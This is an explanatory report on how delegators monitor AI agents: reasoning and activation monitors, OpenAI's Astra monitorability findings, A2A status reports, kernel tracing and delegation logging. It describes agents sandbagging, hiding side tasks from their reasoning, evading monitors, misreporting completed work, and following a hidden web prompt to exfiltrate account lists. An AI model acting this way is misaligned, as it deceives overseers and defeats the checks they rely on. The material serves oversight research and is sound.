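OpenAI tested how much a monitor gains from the agent's reasoning by comparing three monitors: one received the chain of thought without the actions, one received the actions without the chain of thought, and one received both. It used a set of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. In each test, an agent performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the agent did, and the researchers compare the answer with independent evidence.

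The monitor answers three kinds of questions. In the first, the researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether it influenced the agent's answer. In the second, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. In the third, the monitor has to detect a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

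OpenAI summarises the results with a measure called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the product of two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual cases that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

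Both monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than the monitor that saw only actions, as Guan and colleagues had also found. Longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier.

An agent's reasoning helps a monitor catch some kinds of misbehaviour more than others. According to OpenAI, many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the reasoning. But an agent might also deliberately perform badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Its actions would then look like those of a less capable agent, and only its reasoning might reveal the intention. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that access to the chain of thought helped when the agent mentioned a hidden side task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its tool calls. The paper still uses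 action-only monitors in its main experiments, because the reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what the model is doing.

Reasoning text can also look informative and add nothing. In a test on security vulnerabilities in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a rule that used only the final answer did as well as a monitor that used the reasoning. The test therefore gave no evidence that the reasoning met Holmström's condition, which is that a signal must add information to what is already observed. A claim that a monitor benefits from reasoning needs a comparison with the best monitor that doesn't use it.

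### Reading activations instead of text

White-box monitoring can also work without reading the text. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed for this purpose. They screen users' requests, not agents' actions, but they show how the method works and where it fails.

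The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average:

*f*(*S*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ

Here *S* is the prompt, *n* is the number of tokens in it, *x*ⱼ is the list of activations at token *j*, and *w* is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. If the result exceeds a chosen threshold, the system treats the prompt as an attack.

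A probe that averages over the whole prompt works badly on long prompts, because the many harmless tokens dilute the few harmful ones. It missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by taking a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and using the highest of these averages. Their probe missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts, but it missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them.

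A probe needs little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. The one Kramár and colleagues selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Its error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a measure that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. When Flash judged the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about and the probe judged the rest, the error was lower than with either method alone, although the margins of error are wide.

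A probe's advantage for a delegator is that it does not depend on what the model writes down. But it needs access to the model's internals, which usually only the company running the model has. It also produces a score without an explanation, whereas a reviewer can read a chain of thought and judge whether an alert makes sense.

### Whether to trust the reasoning

Tomašev and colleagues' warning that written reasoning may not match a model's internal state is about what researchers call faithfulness. Faithfulness differs from monitorability, which is whether an observer can detect a particular behaviour from the text. A model may give a misleading account of how it solved an equation and still write plainly that it is about to delete a log. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that monitoring does not require complete faithfulness. The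 text must show what the model used it to think about, but hidden reasoning about harmless matters is acceptable.

This reply works best for misbehaviour that takes some planning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites evidence that models are less able to evade a monitor when the task requires them to reason in the chain of thought. Simple misbehaviour doesn't require that reasoning, so the chain of thought may not mention it.

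Developers can also measure how usable a model's reasoning is for monitoring. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the reasoning's legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same result). The frontier models they tested did well on both. But the ratings describe how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues say developers still need separate tests against models that deliberately evade monitoring.

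During training, rewarding a model for reasoning that looks harmless can teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing them. *Learning to Be Monitored* nevertheless proposes training methods to make reasoning more informative, so that a monitor can more easily detect when, for example, a hint has influenced the answer.

The monitor may also share the agent's faults, since OpenAI uses its own models to watch its own models. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied one such fault in ten models. The models judged the same action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier work in a conversation than when a user presented it in a new one. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project's files.

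The bias also made the models worse at telling correct code from incorrect code. When they judged code in a new conversation, they rated a randomly chosen correct solution above an incorrect one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they rated their own code in the same response in which they had written it. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce the bias, and giving the model longer to reason did not reliably remove it.

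The remedy is to show the action to the model in a new conversation. OpenAI's March monitor reviews a finished session from outside, so it should avoid most of this bias. But a new conversation does not remove faults that the agent and the monitor share because of similar training. If both have learned to treat a shortcut as normal, the monitor will not flag it. A monitor from another developer might flag it, and so might people who read a sample of the unflagged sessions. Such a sample would also help OpenAI estimate how much its monitor misses, although reviewers might have to read thousands of sessions to find one serious case.

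### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, called the ability to monitor reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

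In OpenAI's comparison, monitors that read only the chain of thought and monitors that received the full record both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, but part of the improvement came from a test in which Astra hid a forbidden action less skilfully than Sol had, though it was no less inclined to hide it.

Most of the fall was because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When Astra wrote as much as Sol, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in two of the tests. In those, something the researchers had added changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the addition. In these cases, the faithfulness problem did make monitoring worse.

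Astra can also do more without written reasoning and has more control over the reasoning it writes. To measure this control, OpenAI asked models to follow rules about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to keep evidence out of it.

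OpenAI is still investigating why this control increased. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. Outside experts are still worried about the architecture. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. The experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

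OpenAI's case for releasing Astra anyway is that it behaves better than Sol. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 of Sol's. But OpenAI based these judgments on the chain of thought, which generally reveals less for Astra. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases and 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often, about 91 times each. The real difference in detection may be much smaller, and other tests support OpenAI. One test simulated office work and counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data, which occurred at a rate of 3.4% for Astra and 18.8% for Sol.

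OpenAI warns that it would probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour if monitorability keeps falling in this way. It is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read activations.

### What customers can see

OpenAI can read Astra's chain of thought but does not provide it through its external interfaces. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning for two days but had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 to judge whether Astra more often mentioned being tested than its predecessors did.

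A customer who delegates work to Astra can only do black-box monitoring, even if they watch every action live. This will catch an agent that deletes a database, but it can hardly show whether a poor security review came from lack of ability or lack of effort. The customer can't use probes either, because probes need the model's activations. To get white-box evidence, the customer would have to use a model that shows its reasoning or run one whose developer has published its weights.

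OpenAI has extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. This may protect customers from some failures, but they must rely on a monitor whose evidence they cannot examine. OpenAI both supplies the agent and monitors it, so customers in effect delegate the monitoring along with the work.

On the five dimensions, OpenAI's monitor has a process-level target and is white-box, though it reads reasoning text and not activations. Observability is direct because the monitor receives the agent's messages and tool calls. On privacy, the monitoring model has full access, while people see only the conversations that appear problematic. The topology is one-link, but OpenAI applies the monitor to almost every coding agent in the company, so monitoring does not depend on one agent's reports about another. A monitor that reads one run at a time may still miss a plan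 that several agents share. This risk became real in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents jointly attacked the company Hugging Face.

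## Status reports between agents: the Agent2Agent protocol

A delegator that cannot read an agent's reasoning can still ask the agent how the work is going. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for handing tasks to remote agents, gives agents from different companies a common format for such questions and answers. The delegator is often another agent. A2A calls the delegator the client and the remote agent the server.

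Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that also hosts the Model Context Protocol (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). A technical steering committee with members from AWS, Cisco, Google and other companies backs the protocol (Microsoft, 2026). Version 1.0 was still current in late August, when Ghumare published a developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026).

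### Cooperation without a view inside

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. Agents work together based on the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, without having to show each other their memory, tools or plans. This makes it easier to connect agents that different companies have built differently. A translation company, for example, can replace the model behind its agent or keep its glossary secret without disrupting its customers' software.

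The drawback of the Agent2Agent protocol is that the delegator learns little. Ghumare sums up what it gets as an agent card, a task ID and the states the task passes through. The remote agent publishes the card to describe its own identity, skills and address, and Ghumare compares the examples of skills on it to product copy. The card therefore does little to reduce adverse selection, the risk of hiring an agent whose weaknesses are hidden.

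The card also determines how the delegator can follow the work. Live updates and notifications are optional, and an agent whose card doesn't list them must refuse requests for them. A delegator should check the card before handing over a long or urgent task.

### The states of a task

The delegator sends its request in a message. The remote agent can reply with a single message, which leaves nothing to monitor, or create a task. A task has an ID and a status, and can also include a message history and the products of the work, which A2A calls artifacts.

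The definitions in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* require only the ID and the status, and within the status only one of these states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task |
| Working | The agent is processing it |
| Input required | The agent has paused because it needs more information |
| Auth required | The agent has paused until someone supplies authentication |
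| Completed | The task has finished successfully |
| Failed | The task has ended with an error |
| Canceled | The task stopped before completion |
| Rejected | The agent has declined the task, at the start or later |

A ninth value covers unknown states. The last four states in the table are final, so a delegator who finds a mistake in a completed translation has to open a new task.

An agent can follow these rules and still report only "working" for hours. The task has no standard field for the share of work done, the expected finishing time or the money spent. Agents can put such details in a message or in the task's metadata, but the delegator has to arrange that with them.

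Suppose a publisher's agent sends a ten-chapter machine manual to a translation agent and asks for live updates. The job stalls halfway:

| Time | Event | What the publisher's agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | It sends the manual and receives a task marked "submitted" | The translation agent has the job |
| 9:01 | Status update: "working" | The translation agent reports that it has started |
| 9:30 | Artifact update: chapters 1 to 5 | Half the translation is ready to check |
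| 9:35 | Status update: "input required", with a question about which of two terms to use for a valve | The work has paused, and why |
| 9:45 | It sends the term under the same task ID, and the state returns to "working" | The translation agent reports that it has resumed |
| 9:50 | The connection drops | Nothing |
| 10:00 | It subscribes again and receives the current task: "working" since 9:45, chapters 1 to 5 | No chapter has arrived since the question |
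| 11:00 | It requests the task again and gets the same answer | The translation agent is slow or stuck |
| 11:01 | It asks for cancellation, and the state becomes "canceled" | It can give chapters 6 to 10 to another agent |

The first pause was easy to handle because the translation agent reported it. The second was harder because an agent can show "working" with an old timestamp whether it is stuck or translating a long chapter. By Holmström's condition, repeating that status adds no information if the agent would send it equally often in either case. The missing chapters were better evidence that the agent was stuck, since the first five had taken only half an hour.

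### Three ways to follow a task

A delegator can follow a task in three ways. With polling, the delegator requests the task's current state at intervals. With streaming, it keeps a connection open and receives each update as it happens. With push notifications, it registers a web address, called a webhook, and the remote agent sends updates there.

| Method | Delay | Traffic | If the connection drops |
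|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | Up to one interval | One request per interval, even if nothing has changed | The next successful request returns the current state |
| Streaming | Very short | One open connection and one event per update | The delegator can subscribe again and get the current state, but may have missed messages |
| Push notification | Short, if delivery works | One request per notification | The delegator has no open connection to lose, but a notification may never arrive |

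For a two-hour job with four updates, polling every minute takes about 120 requests and finds each update after half a minute on average. Polling every ten minutes takes 12 requests, but the average delay rises to five minutes. If one of the updates is a question, the remote agent sits idle until the next poll. Streaming or push notifications would deliver each update almost immediately. Polling is still useful because, as Ghumare points out, it works even behind a firewall that blocks all incoming traffic.

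A delegator who uses none of these methods may hear nothing for a long time, because by default the call that sends an ordinary request does not return until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but a bad choice for a twenty-minute research job, where the connection may time out before the call returns.

No method guarantees that every message arrives. A delegator that reconnects to a stream receives the task's current state, but it may have missed a message such as "chapter 3 contains an illegible diagram". The specification therefore warns against relying on messages for critical information. The remote agent must try to deliver each push notification at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures. Its server decides when to send one, typically after a significant change of state, according to *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations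 for Long-Running Tasks*. If no notification arrives, nothing may have changed, the agent may have crashed, or a notification may have been lost. A delegator can use push notifications for speed and poll occasionally in case one is lost.

### What the delegator can do with the reports

The simplest use is a timeout. The publisher's agent gave up after more than an hour without a new chapter. A timeout works even when the delegatee's reports are wrong, because it needs only the delegator's own clock and the time of the last delivery.

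Timeouts that are too short also cause problems. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a task may pass back and forth between marginally qualified agents, and that one failure may set off a wasteful series of reassignments. They suggest making agents wait before they can bid for a task again, or charging fees that rise with frequent reassignment. A delegator also has to account for the work lost when it switches agents. A new translation agent, for example, would have to learn the manual's terminology before starting chapter 6.

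A2A has states for starting and finishing a task but none for running low on money or other resources, so the two sides have to agree in advance on how to report a budget warning. The delegatee still supplies the figures, but if the money comes from the delegator's account, the delegator can check the balance itself or set a spending cap.

When a delegator asks to cancel a task, the remote agent tries to stop it, but the specification does not guarantee success, for example because the task may have already finished. The "canceled" status is only the remote agent's own report, so if the agent can place orders or change files, the delegator should also withdraw its access.

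The two paused states are natural points to bring in a person. The publisher's agent might look up the term for a valve itself but ask an employee before granting access to a confidential drawing. Several observers can subscribe to a task and receive the same events in the same order, so an employee can follow the job alongside the publisher's agent. But escalation depends on the delegatee recognising that it needs help. If a translation agent guesses the term wrongly instead of asking, the task never enters "input required" and is marked "completed" with the mistake in it.

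### What "completed" proves

"Completed" officially means that the task finished successfully, but the remote agent applies the label. A short sample program in Ghumare's guide reports "working", calls the agent, sends whatever text comes back as the result, and then reports "completed" with the message "Done!", without ever examining the text. The sample is meant for beginners, and a commercial service may well test its work before reporting success, but the protocol doesn't show the delegator whether it did.

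The protocol's security features help the delegator confirm who sent a report, but the report may still be false. The remote agent has to send credentials with each push notification, which makes it harder for an outsider to fake one, and version 1.0 added signed agent cards that help confirm an agent's identity. The delegator can therefore be fairly sure who reported that the work was complete, which is useful in a dispute because a known company can be held to its claim.

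Reports of trouble are usually more believable than reports of success. A delegatee that wants to be paid or hired again has little reason to invent a failure, though it might exaggerate its need for a larger budget. A delegator can therefore reasonably act on a "failed" status at once and test the work when the status is "completed".

The best addition is an intermediate product that the delegator can test. A2A lets agents deliver artifacts in pieces but doesn't require it, so the publisher's agent should ask for each chapter as soon as it is ready. It could then compare the numbers and safety warnings in the translation with those in the original, and a human translator could read a page or two. This would expose a wrong term in chapter 1 before it spread to the other nine chapters. The checks should continue to the end, because later chapters may be worse. This works less well for tasks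 such as finding the cause of a rare software fault, where there may be nothing to test until the agent finds the cause.

The delegator should also keep its own copy of every report. The remote agent keeps the task's history and decides which messages to store in it, so a message that matters later may be missing. For stronger evidence, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the delegatee commit to publishing its milestones on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The agreement could also name a backup agent that takes over automatically if the first one fails to submit valid proof of progress by a deadline.

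A permanent record shows what the delegatee claimed and when, but not whether the claim was true, so it works best alongside tests of the work itself. For an ordinary translation, it is probably enough for both sides to keep copies. A blockchain makes more sense when a third party has to settle a dispute and has no reason to trust either side's copies.

### Related standards

The Model Context Protocol covers how an agent uses tools and data sources, while A2A covers how it delegates work to another agent. The two have become more alike. Metavert's *A2A Protocol (Agent-to-Agent Protocol)* reports that the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol added an extension called Tasks for long-running work. An agent that starts an hour-long database search needs to know how the search is going, just as the publisher's agent does with its translation. But a tool usually performs one defined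 operation, while a remote agent chooses its own methods and may pass work on. A "working" status from an agent therefore gives less information about what is being done than the same status from a tool.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for describing agents' activity. It records a run as a trace, a set of timed steps such as calls to a model or a tool. A trace can show much more of the process than an A2A status does, and it depends less on the model's description of its work because the software around the model usually writes it. But traces normally go to the company that runs the agent, and an outside delegator sees them only if that company shares them. Even a complete trace may not show which delegation an action belongs to.

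### Evidence from use

More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation describes uses in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. For example, Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, including for long-running tasks. Both foundations have an interest in promoting the protocol, and an organisation can support a standard without using it much. The number of supporters doesn't measure how many tasks agents delegate through A2A, or how closely anyone monitors them.

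Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how accurate A2A status reports are. The nearest evidence is the Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected about agents misreporting their work, but the study was not about A2A, and the complaints do not give an error rate for status reports. Researchers could measure that rate by giving remote agents tasks with reliable tests and counting how often work reported as "completed" fails them.

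In terms of the five dimensions, A2A lets the delegator observe a black-box delegatee directly. Monitoring can target the process, but the delegator sees only the states, messages and intermediate products that the delegatee chooses to send. A2A fits neither privacy option well, because the delegatee can withhold its data without proving anything about it. The topology is one-link, so if the translation agent passes chapter 6 to another agent, that becomes a separate task between those two, and the publisher's agent sees only its own task, still marked "working".

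## Working out from company logs what an agent did

With indirect monitoring, a delegator doesn't have to rely on an agent's own reports. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching databases and code repositories for changes, as well as shared folders. For example, if an agent is removing duplicate entries from a company's customer database, the company can count the remaining duplicates every hour.

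As with the shared folder in the sales example, the company can't use the count to detect events elsewhere, such as the agent sending customers' addresses to an outside service. If an employee is removing duplicates at the same time, the company also can't tell from the count how many the agent removed.

### Traces in a code repository

Code repositories keep a history of every change and its author, which should make it easier to work out what an agent did. Coding agents often leave traces in that history, such as a line naming the agent as co-author or a characteristic branch name. But *Agentic Much* (2026) points out that users can switch all of these off in the agent's settings.

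*Agent or Human* (2026) tested whether software can recognise agents' changes without such signatures, using 7.8 million changes from 1,226 repositories. Given one change by an agent and one by a person, the best detector picked out the agent's about 86% of the time. But at the proportion of agent changes found in the data, only a third of the changes it flagged came from agents. Most of the signal came from wordy messages and the size of the change, so an agent told to write short messages would probably be harder to spot.

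Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, got a much better result on the easier question of telling coding agents apart. His classifier distinguished five agents with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 97.2%. But all 33,580 proposed changes came from agents, so the score doesn't measure how well a company could separate agents' work from employees' work. Even perfect detection would not reveal which task a change belonged to.

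### Watching from the operating system

The operating system offers more detailed evidence, because almost everything a program does passes through the kernel, the core that controls files, running programs and network connections. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, which lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the kernel, to record which files the agent opens and which programs it starts. It also captures the agent's messages to the language model before they are encrypted, and the model's replies after they are decrypted.

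AgentSight then links actions to the model responses that caused them. It uses three clues: whether the agent or a program it started performed the action, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether the action used a filename, address or command from the response. A second language model checks the linked record for signs of trouble.

In one test, an agent had to download and build a program. The program's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made it send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 recorded events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. The agent's own log might have shown only that a script had run successfully. Monitoring slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% across the only three tasks Zheng and colleagues measured.

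These clues fail when the effect comes much later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a malicious script, schedules it to run every hour and then exits. By the time the script runs, the time window has closed, and the system's scheduler starts it rather than the agent. AgentLoupe labels the script when the agent writes it. Any program that opens the file takes on the label, so an investigator can trace the script's later network connection back to the exchange with the model that produced it. The same method linked a session in which an agent planted a harmful instruction in a file to a separate session in which an agent obeyed it.

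Labelling slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, while AgentSight slowed them by 1.7% to 4.5%. Labels can also spread to programs that have little to do with the agent, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often their links are wrong or missing. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor that tracks only programs and files and does not read the exchanges with the model. It deliberately links too much. When a program that the agent started ends, the program that launched it takes on its mark, even if no data passed between them. Such a link gives a company reason to investigate whether an agent leaked a file, but it doesn't prove that the file's contents went anywhere.

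### Which actions belonged to which task

A company's agent may read a document in one cloud service, look up a customer in another and post the result in a chat channel. A kernel monitor watches only one machine, so the company also needs the logs from these services. These logs typically record who did what and when, but not the delegation, meaning the particular grant of authority under which the agent acted.

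In June 2026, two authors at a log-analysis company proposed a common information model (CIM) to fill this gap. They show that ordinary logs cannot settle which actions belonged to which delegation. To see why, suppose an employee gives the same agent two tasks at once. One is to summarise last quarter's sales, and the other is to prepare a staffing notice for the whole company. Within ten seconds, the logs record six events:

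| Logged event | Grouping A | Grouping B |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sales spreadsheet | Sales | Sales |
| Search customer records | Sales | Sales |
| Read the staff list | Staffing | Staffing |
| Read the pay table | Staffing | Sales |
| Create a document | Sales | Staffing |
| Post to the company-wide channel | Staffing | Sales |

In grouping A, the sales task used only sales and customer data. In grouping B, it read the pay table and posted to the whole company. Both groupings have the same user, agent, actions and times, so the logs are identical.

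CIM's designers prove the general result by treating logging as a function that discards information:

*F*(*E*, *C*, *A*, *D*, *R*) = (*E*, *C*, *A*)

Here *E* is the set of events, *C* the causal links between them, *A* their attributes (such as user and time), *D* the set of delegations and *R* the record of which event belongs to which delegation. *R* does not appear on the right-hand side, so the log is the same whatever *R* is, and nobody can recover *R* from it. If each of the two tasks has at least one of the six events, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to assign the events to the tasks, and all produce the same log.

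The proof is short because its conclusion is close to its assumption that the log contains nothing equivalent to *R*. It doesn't show that investigators usually guess wrong, and most people would correctly assign the sales spreadsheet to the sales task. But the pay table matters most here, and the employee who has to explain why an agent read it needs more than a plausible guess. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that if a log format leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, no matter how many events the log contains.

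Better tracing alone does not solve the problem. A trace links each step to the step that caused it, but this may not group steps by the request that authorized them. An agent that searches three services in parallel for one task may produce three unconnected traces, while one that works through a queue overnight may handle two employees' requests in a single trace. An agent identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues proposed doesn't separate the tasks either, because the same agent performed all six actions.

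### Recording the delegation at a gateway

CIM adds the missing information to the log. It has four requirements:

- Each delegation has a lasting identifier, which nobody reuses for another grant of authority.
- The log stores this identifier separately from any trace, so that one delegation can cover several traces and one trace can contain several delegations.
- When an agent passes work on, the new delegation records which one it came from. A search for everything done under the sales task then also finds the actions of a second agent that made the charts.
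- Every service's actions use a common vocabulary, such as "read", "write" and "share". A "download" in one service and a "get" in another both count as reading.

*SARC* (2026) handles the third requirement by storing with every action the whole chain of delegation, from the person who gave the original task to the agent that acted. An investigator can then see who was responsible from a single record. CIM stores only the previous delegation, which keeps records shorter, but if one record is missing, the delegations and actions that followed may not be traceable to that person.

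A gateway, which is software that sits between the agent and its tools, adds the identifiers. It can be, for example, a proxy for all of the agent's requests. When an employee starts a task, the gateway creates an identifier and ties it to the employee's verified login. Each time the agent calls a tool, the gateway attaches the identifier to the call, translates the action into the common vocabulary and writes a record. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as unknown. The gateway does not block calls.

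A gateway's records let a company see what an agent did without relying on the agent's own account or inferring its actions from their effects. The agent can't easily attribute its actions to another task, because the gateway accepts only identifiers that it has created or checked. Someone who can edit the gateway's records could still falsify them, although cryptographic receipts would make this harder.

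### How badly the alternatives do

CIM's designers tested how well an investigator could group actions by delegation without these identifiers. They simulated a company with 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and a million files. Depending on the run, 10% to 40% of users had at least two delegations under way at once. The agents followed three patterns: reading from several services in parallel and combining the results, passing work to other agents, and repeatedly retrying after failures.

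The designers compared three ways of grouping the actions. One used only traces, which were available for 60% to 80% of events. Another grouped actions that happened close together in time. The third combined traces and time with the user, agent and tool, much as security teams do today. For each method, the table gives the median number of groupings that still fitted the evidence and the median recall, which is the share of a delegation's actions that the method put together.

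| Work pattern | Traces only | Time only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reading | 1 grouping, 6% recall | 169 groupings, 100% recall | 1,543 groupings, 100% recall |
| Several agents | 1 grouping, 100% recall | 10,856 groupings, 100% recall | 107,718 groupings, 100% recall |
| Trial and error | 1 grouping, 4% recall | 130 groupings, 100% recall | 1,107 groupings, 100% recall |

Traces gave a single answer, but for two of the patterns it left out nearly everything. A typical delegation had split into 35 unconnected pieces in parallel reading and 55 in trial and error. Traces worked well with several agents only because the simulation happened to give each delegation one connected trace. (In their discussion, the designers attribute the figure of 10,856 to the traces-only method, but this contradicts their own table of results.)

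The other methods' 100% recall means only that they missed no actions. Recall does not penalize a method for including the wrong actions, so putting the whole day's log into one group would also score 100%. A method that leaves 1,543 possible groupings is little help to an investigator who has to show that the sales task, and not the staffing task, read the pay table.

CIM left one possible grouping and had 100% recall, but this was almost guaranteed because the gateway's identifiers also served as the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows how badly the other methods do under difficult conditions, which the designers chose to expose those methods' weaknesses. A small firm whose employees run one task at a time might manage with timestamps. CIM's perfect score also covers only the calls that passed through the gateway, about 80% in the simulation. The rest would be missing from the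 gateway's records.

The designers also ran a small deployment with real tool calls, which produced about 70,000 events. The median delay per call was 0.01 milliseconds, and 95% of calls were delayed by at most 0.29 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a language model's response time. Storage grew more noticeably, from 341 to 588 bytes per event. At the simulation's volumes of 4 million to a billion events a day, this increase would add about 1 to 250 gigabytes of logs daily.

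CIM would save investigators time mainly by reducing the number of steps needed to answer a question. By the designers' count, a typical question takes 6 to 14 steps with ordinary logs, such as matching user names across services or removing repeated attempts, and one to three with CIM. The searches ran at about the same speed with both.

### Noticing when a task goes too far

Once a log groups actions by delegation, software can check whether a task is spreading beyond its original scope, which is known in CIM as drift. A delegation's envelope is the set of all combinations of tool type, action, resource type and sensitivity in its records, including the records of any re-delegations. Drift occurs when the envelope grows in a way the company monitors, without anyone having granted wider authority.

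In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales, and the agent takes four steps:

| Step | What is new in the envelope | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sales spreadsheet | Reading sales data | Within the task |
| Search the customer database for customer segments | Searching customer records | Plausible for the task |
| Read the table of employees' pay | Reading pay data | Beyond the task |
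| Post a detailed breakdown to a broad Slack channel | Sharing with a wide audience | Spreads the results widely |

Each step might look normal in its own service's log. The HR system records an authorised user reading a table, and Slack records a message. An identifier shared by the two logs shows that both actions were part of the same task.

A simple detector could use the first two steps as a baseline and raise an alert when a later step adds something serious, such as reading sensitive data or sharing for the first time, unless someone has approved the change. In this example, it could raise an alert when the agent reads the pay table, before it posts anything. But the gateway doesn't block calls, so somebody would have to respond quickly or another system would have to stop the agent.

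The order of the steps matters. If the agent had read the pay table first, pay data would be part of the baseline, so the detector would not react to it. Sharing is also hard to judge, because the user may have wanted the summary posted. In another of the designers' examples, an agent properly posts a sales memo to a restricted finance channel. Both posts go to the company's own chat system, so the detector can tell them apart only if the log records how wide the audience is. CIM has an optional field for this, but somebody has to fill it in correctly. The designers have not measured how often such a detector would miss drift or raise false alarms.

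An alert also wouldn't show why the agent read the pay table. The agent may have misunderstood the request or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a customer record. In either case, CIM assigns the action to the sales task because the agent used that task's authority. The company can then work out which data to check and whom to ask, but it can't conclude that the employee wanted the agent to read the table.

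### Actions outside the gateway

The gateway cannot record an action that bypasses it, such as a script contacting a service directly. The company can therefore treat a call missing from the log as one that did not happen only if it blocks every other route. A kernel monitor on the agent's machine could record the script and its network connection, but not an employee's use of a personal device.

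A dishonest employee could also divide a leak into small tasks. Agents could read ten confidential documents in ten separate tasks, then send the results outside the company in an eleventh. No single task's envelope would look alarming, but an investigator could still search for everything done on that employee's behalf, because each identifier leads back to a verified login. An unusual number of very short tasks might attract attention too.

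CIM intrudes less on privacy than AgentSight, which reads the agent's exchanges with the model. CIM needs only metadata: who delegated the task, which agent acted, what kind of action it took and on which resource. The drift detector can identify when an agent reads pay data and then posts a message, without storing anyone's salary or the message itself. Somebody would have to open the message to find out whether it contained salaries. Even without such content, a list of the files an employee's agent opened shows what the employee was working on and when, so the law still limits how a company may keep and use these records.

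Few companies seem able to do even the basic tracing that CIM builds on. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), only 28% of organisations could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all their environments, according to a press release on Business Wire. Strata Identity, a vendor in this field, commissioned the survey. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites the 28% as the share that can trace actions to a human sponsor, but the release also counts tracing to a system, so the share that can trace them to a person may be lower.

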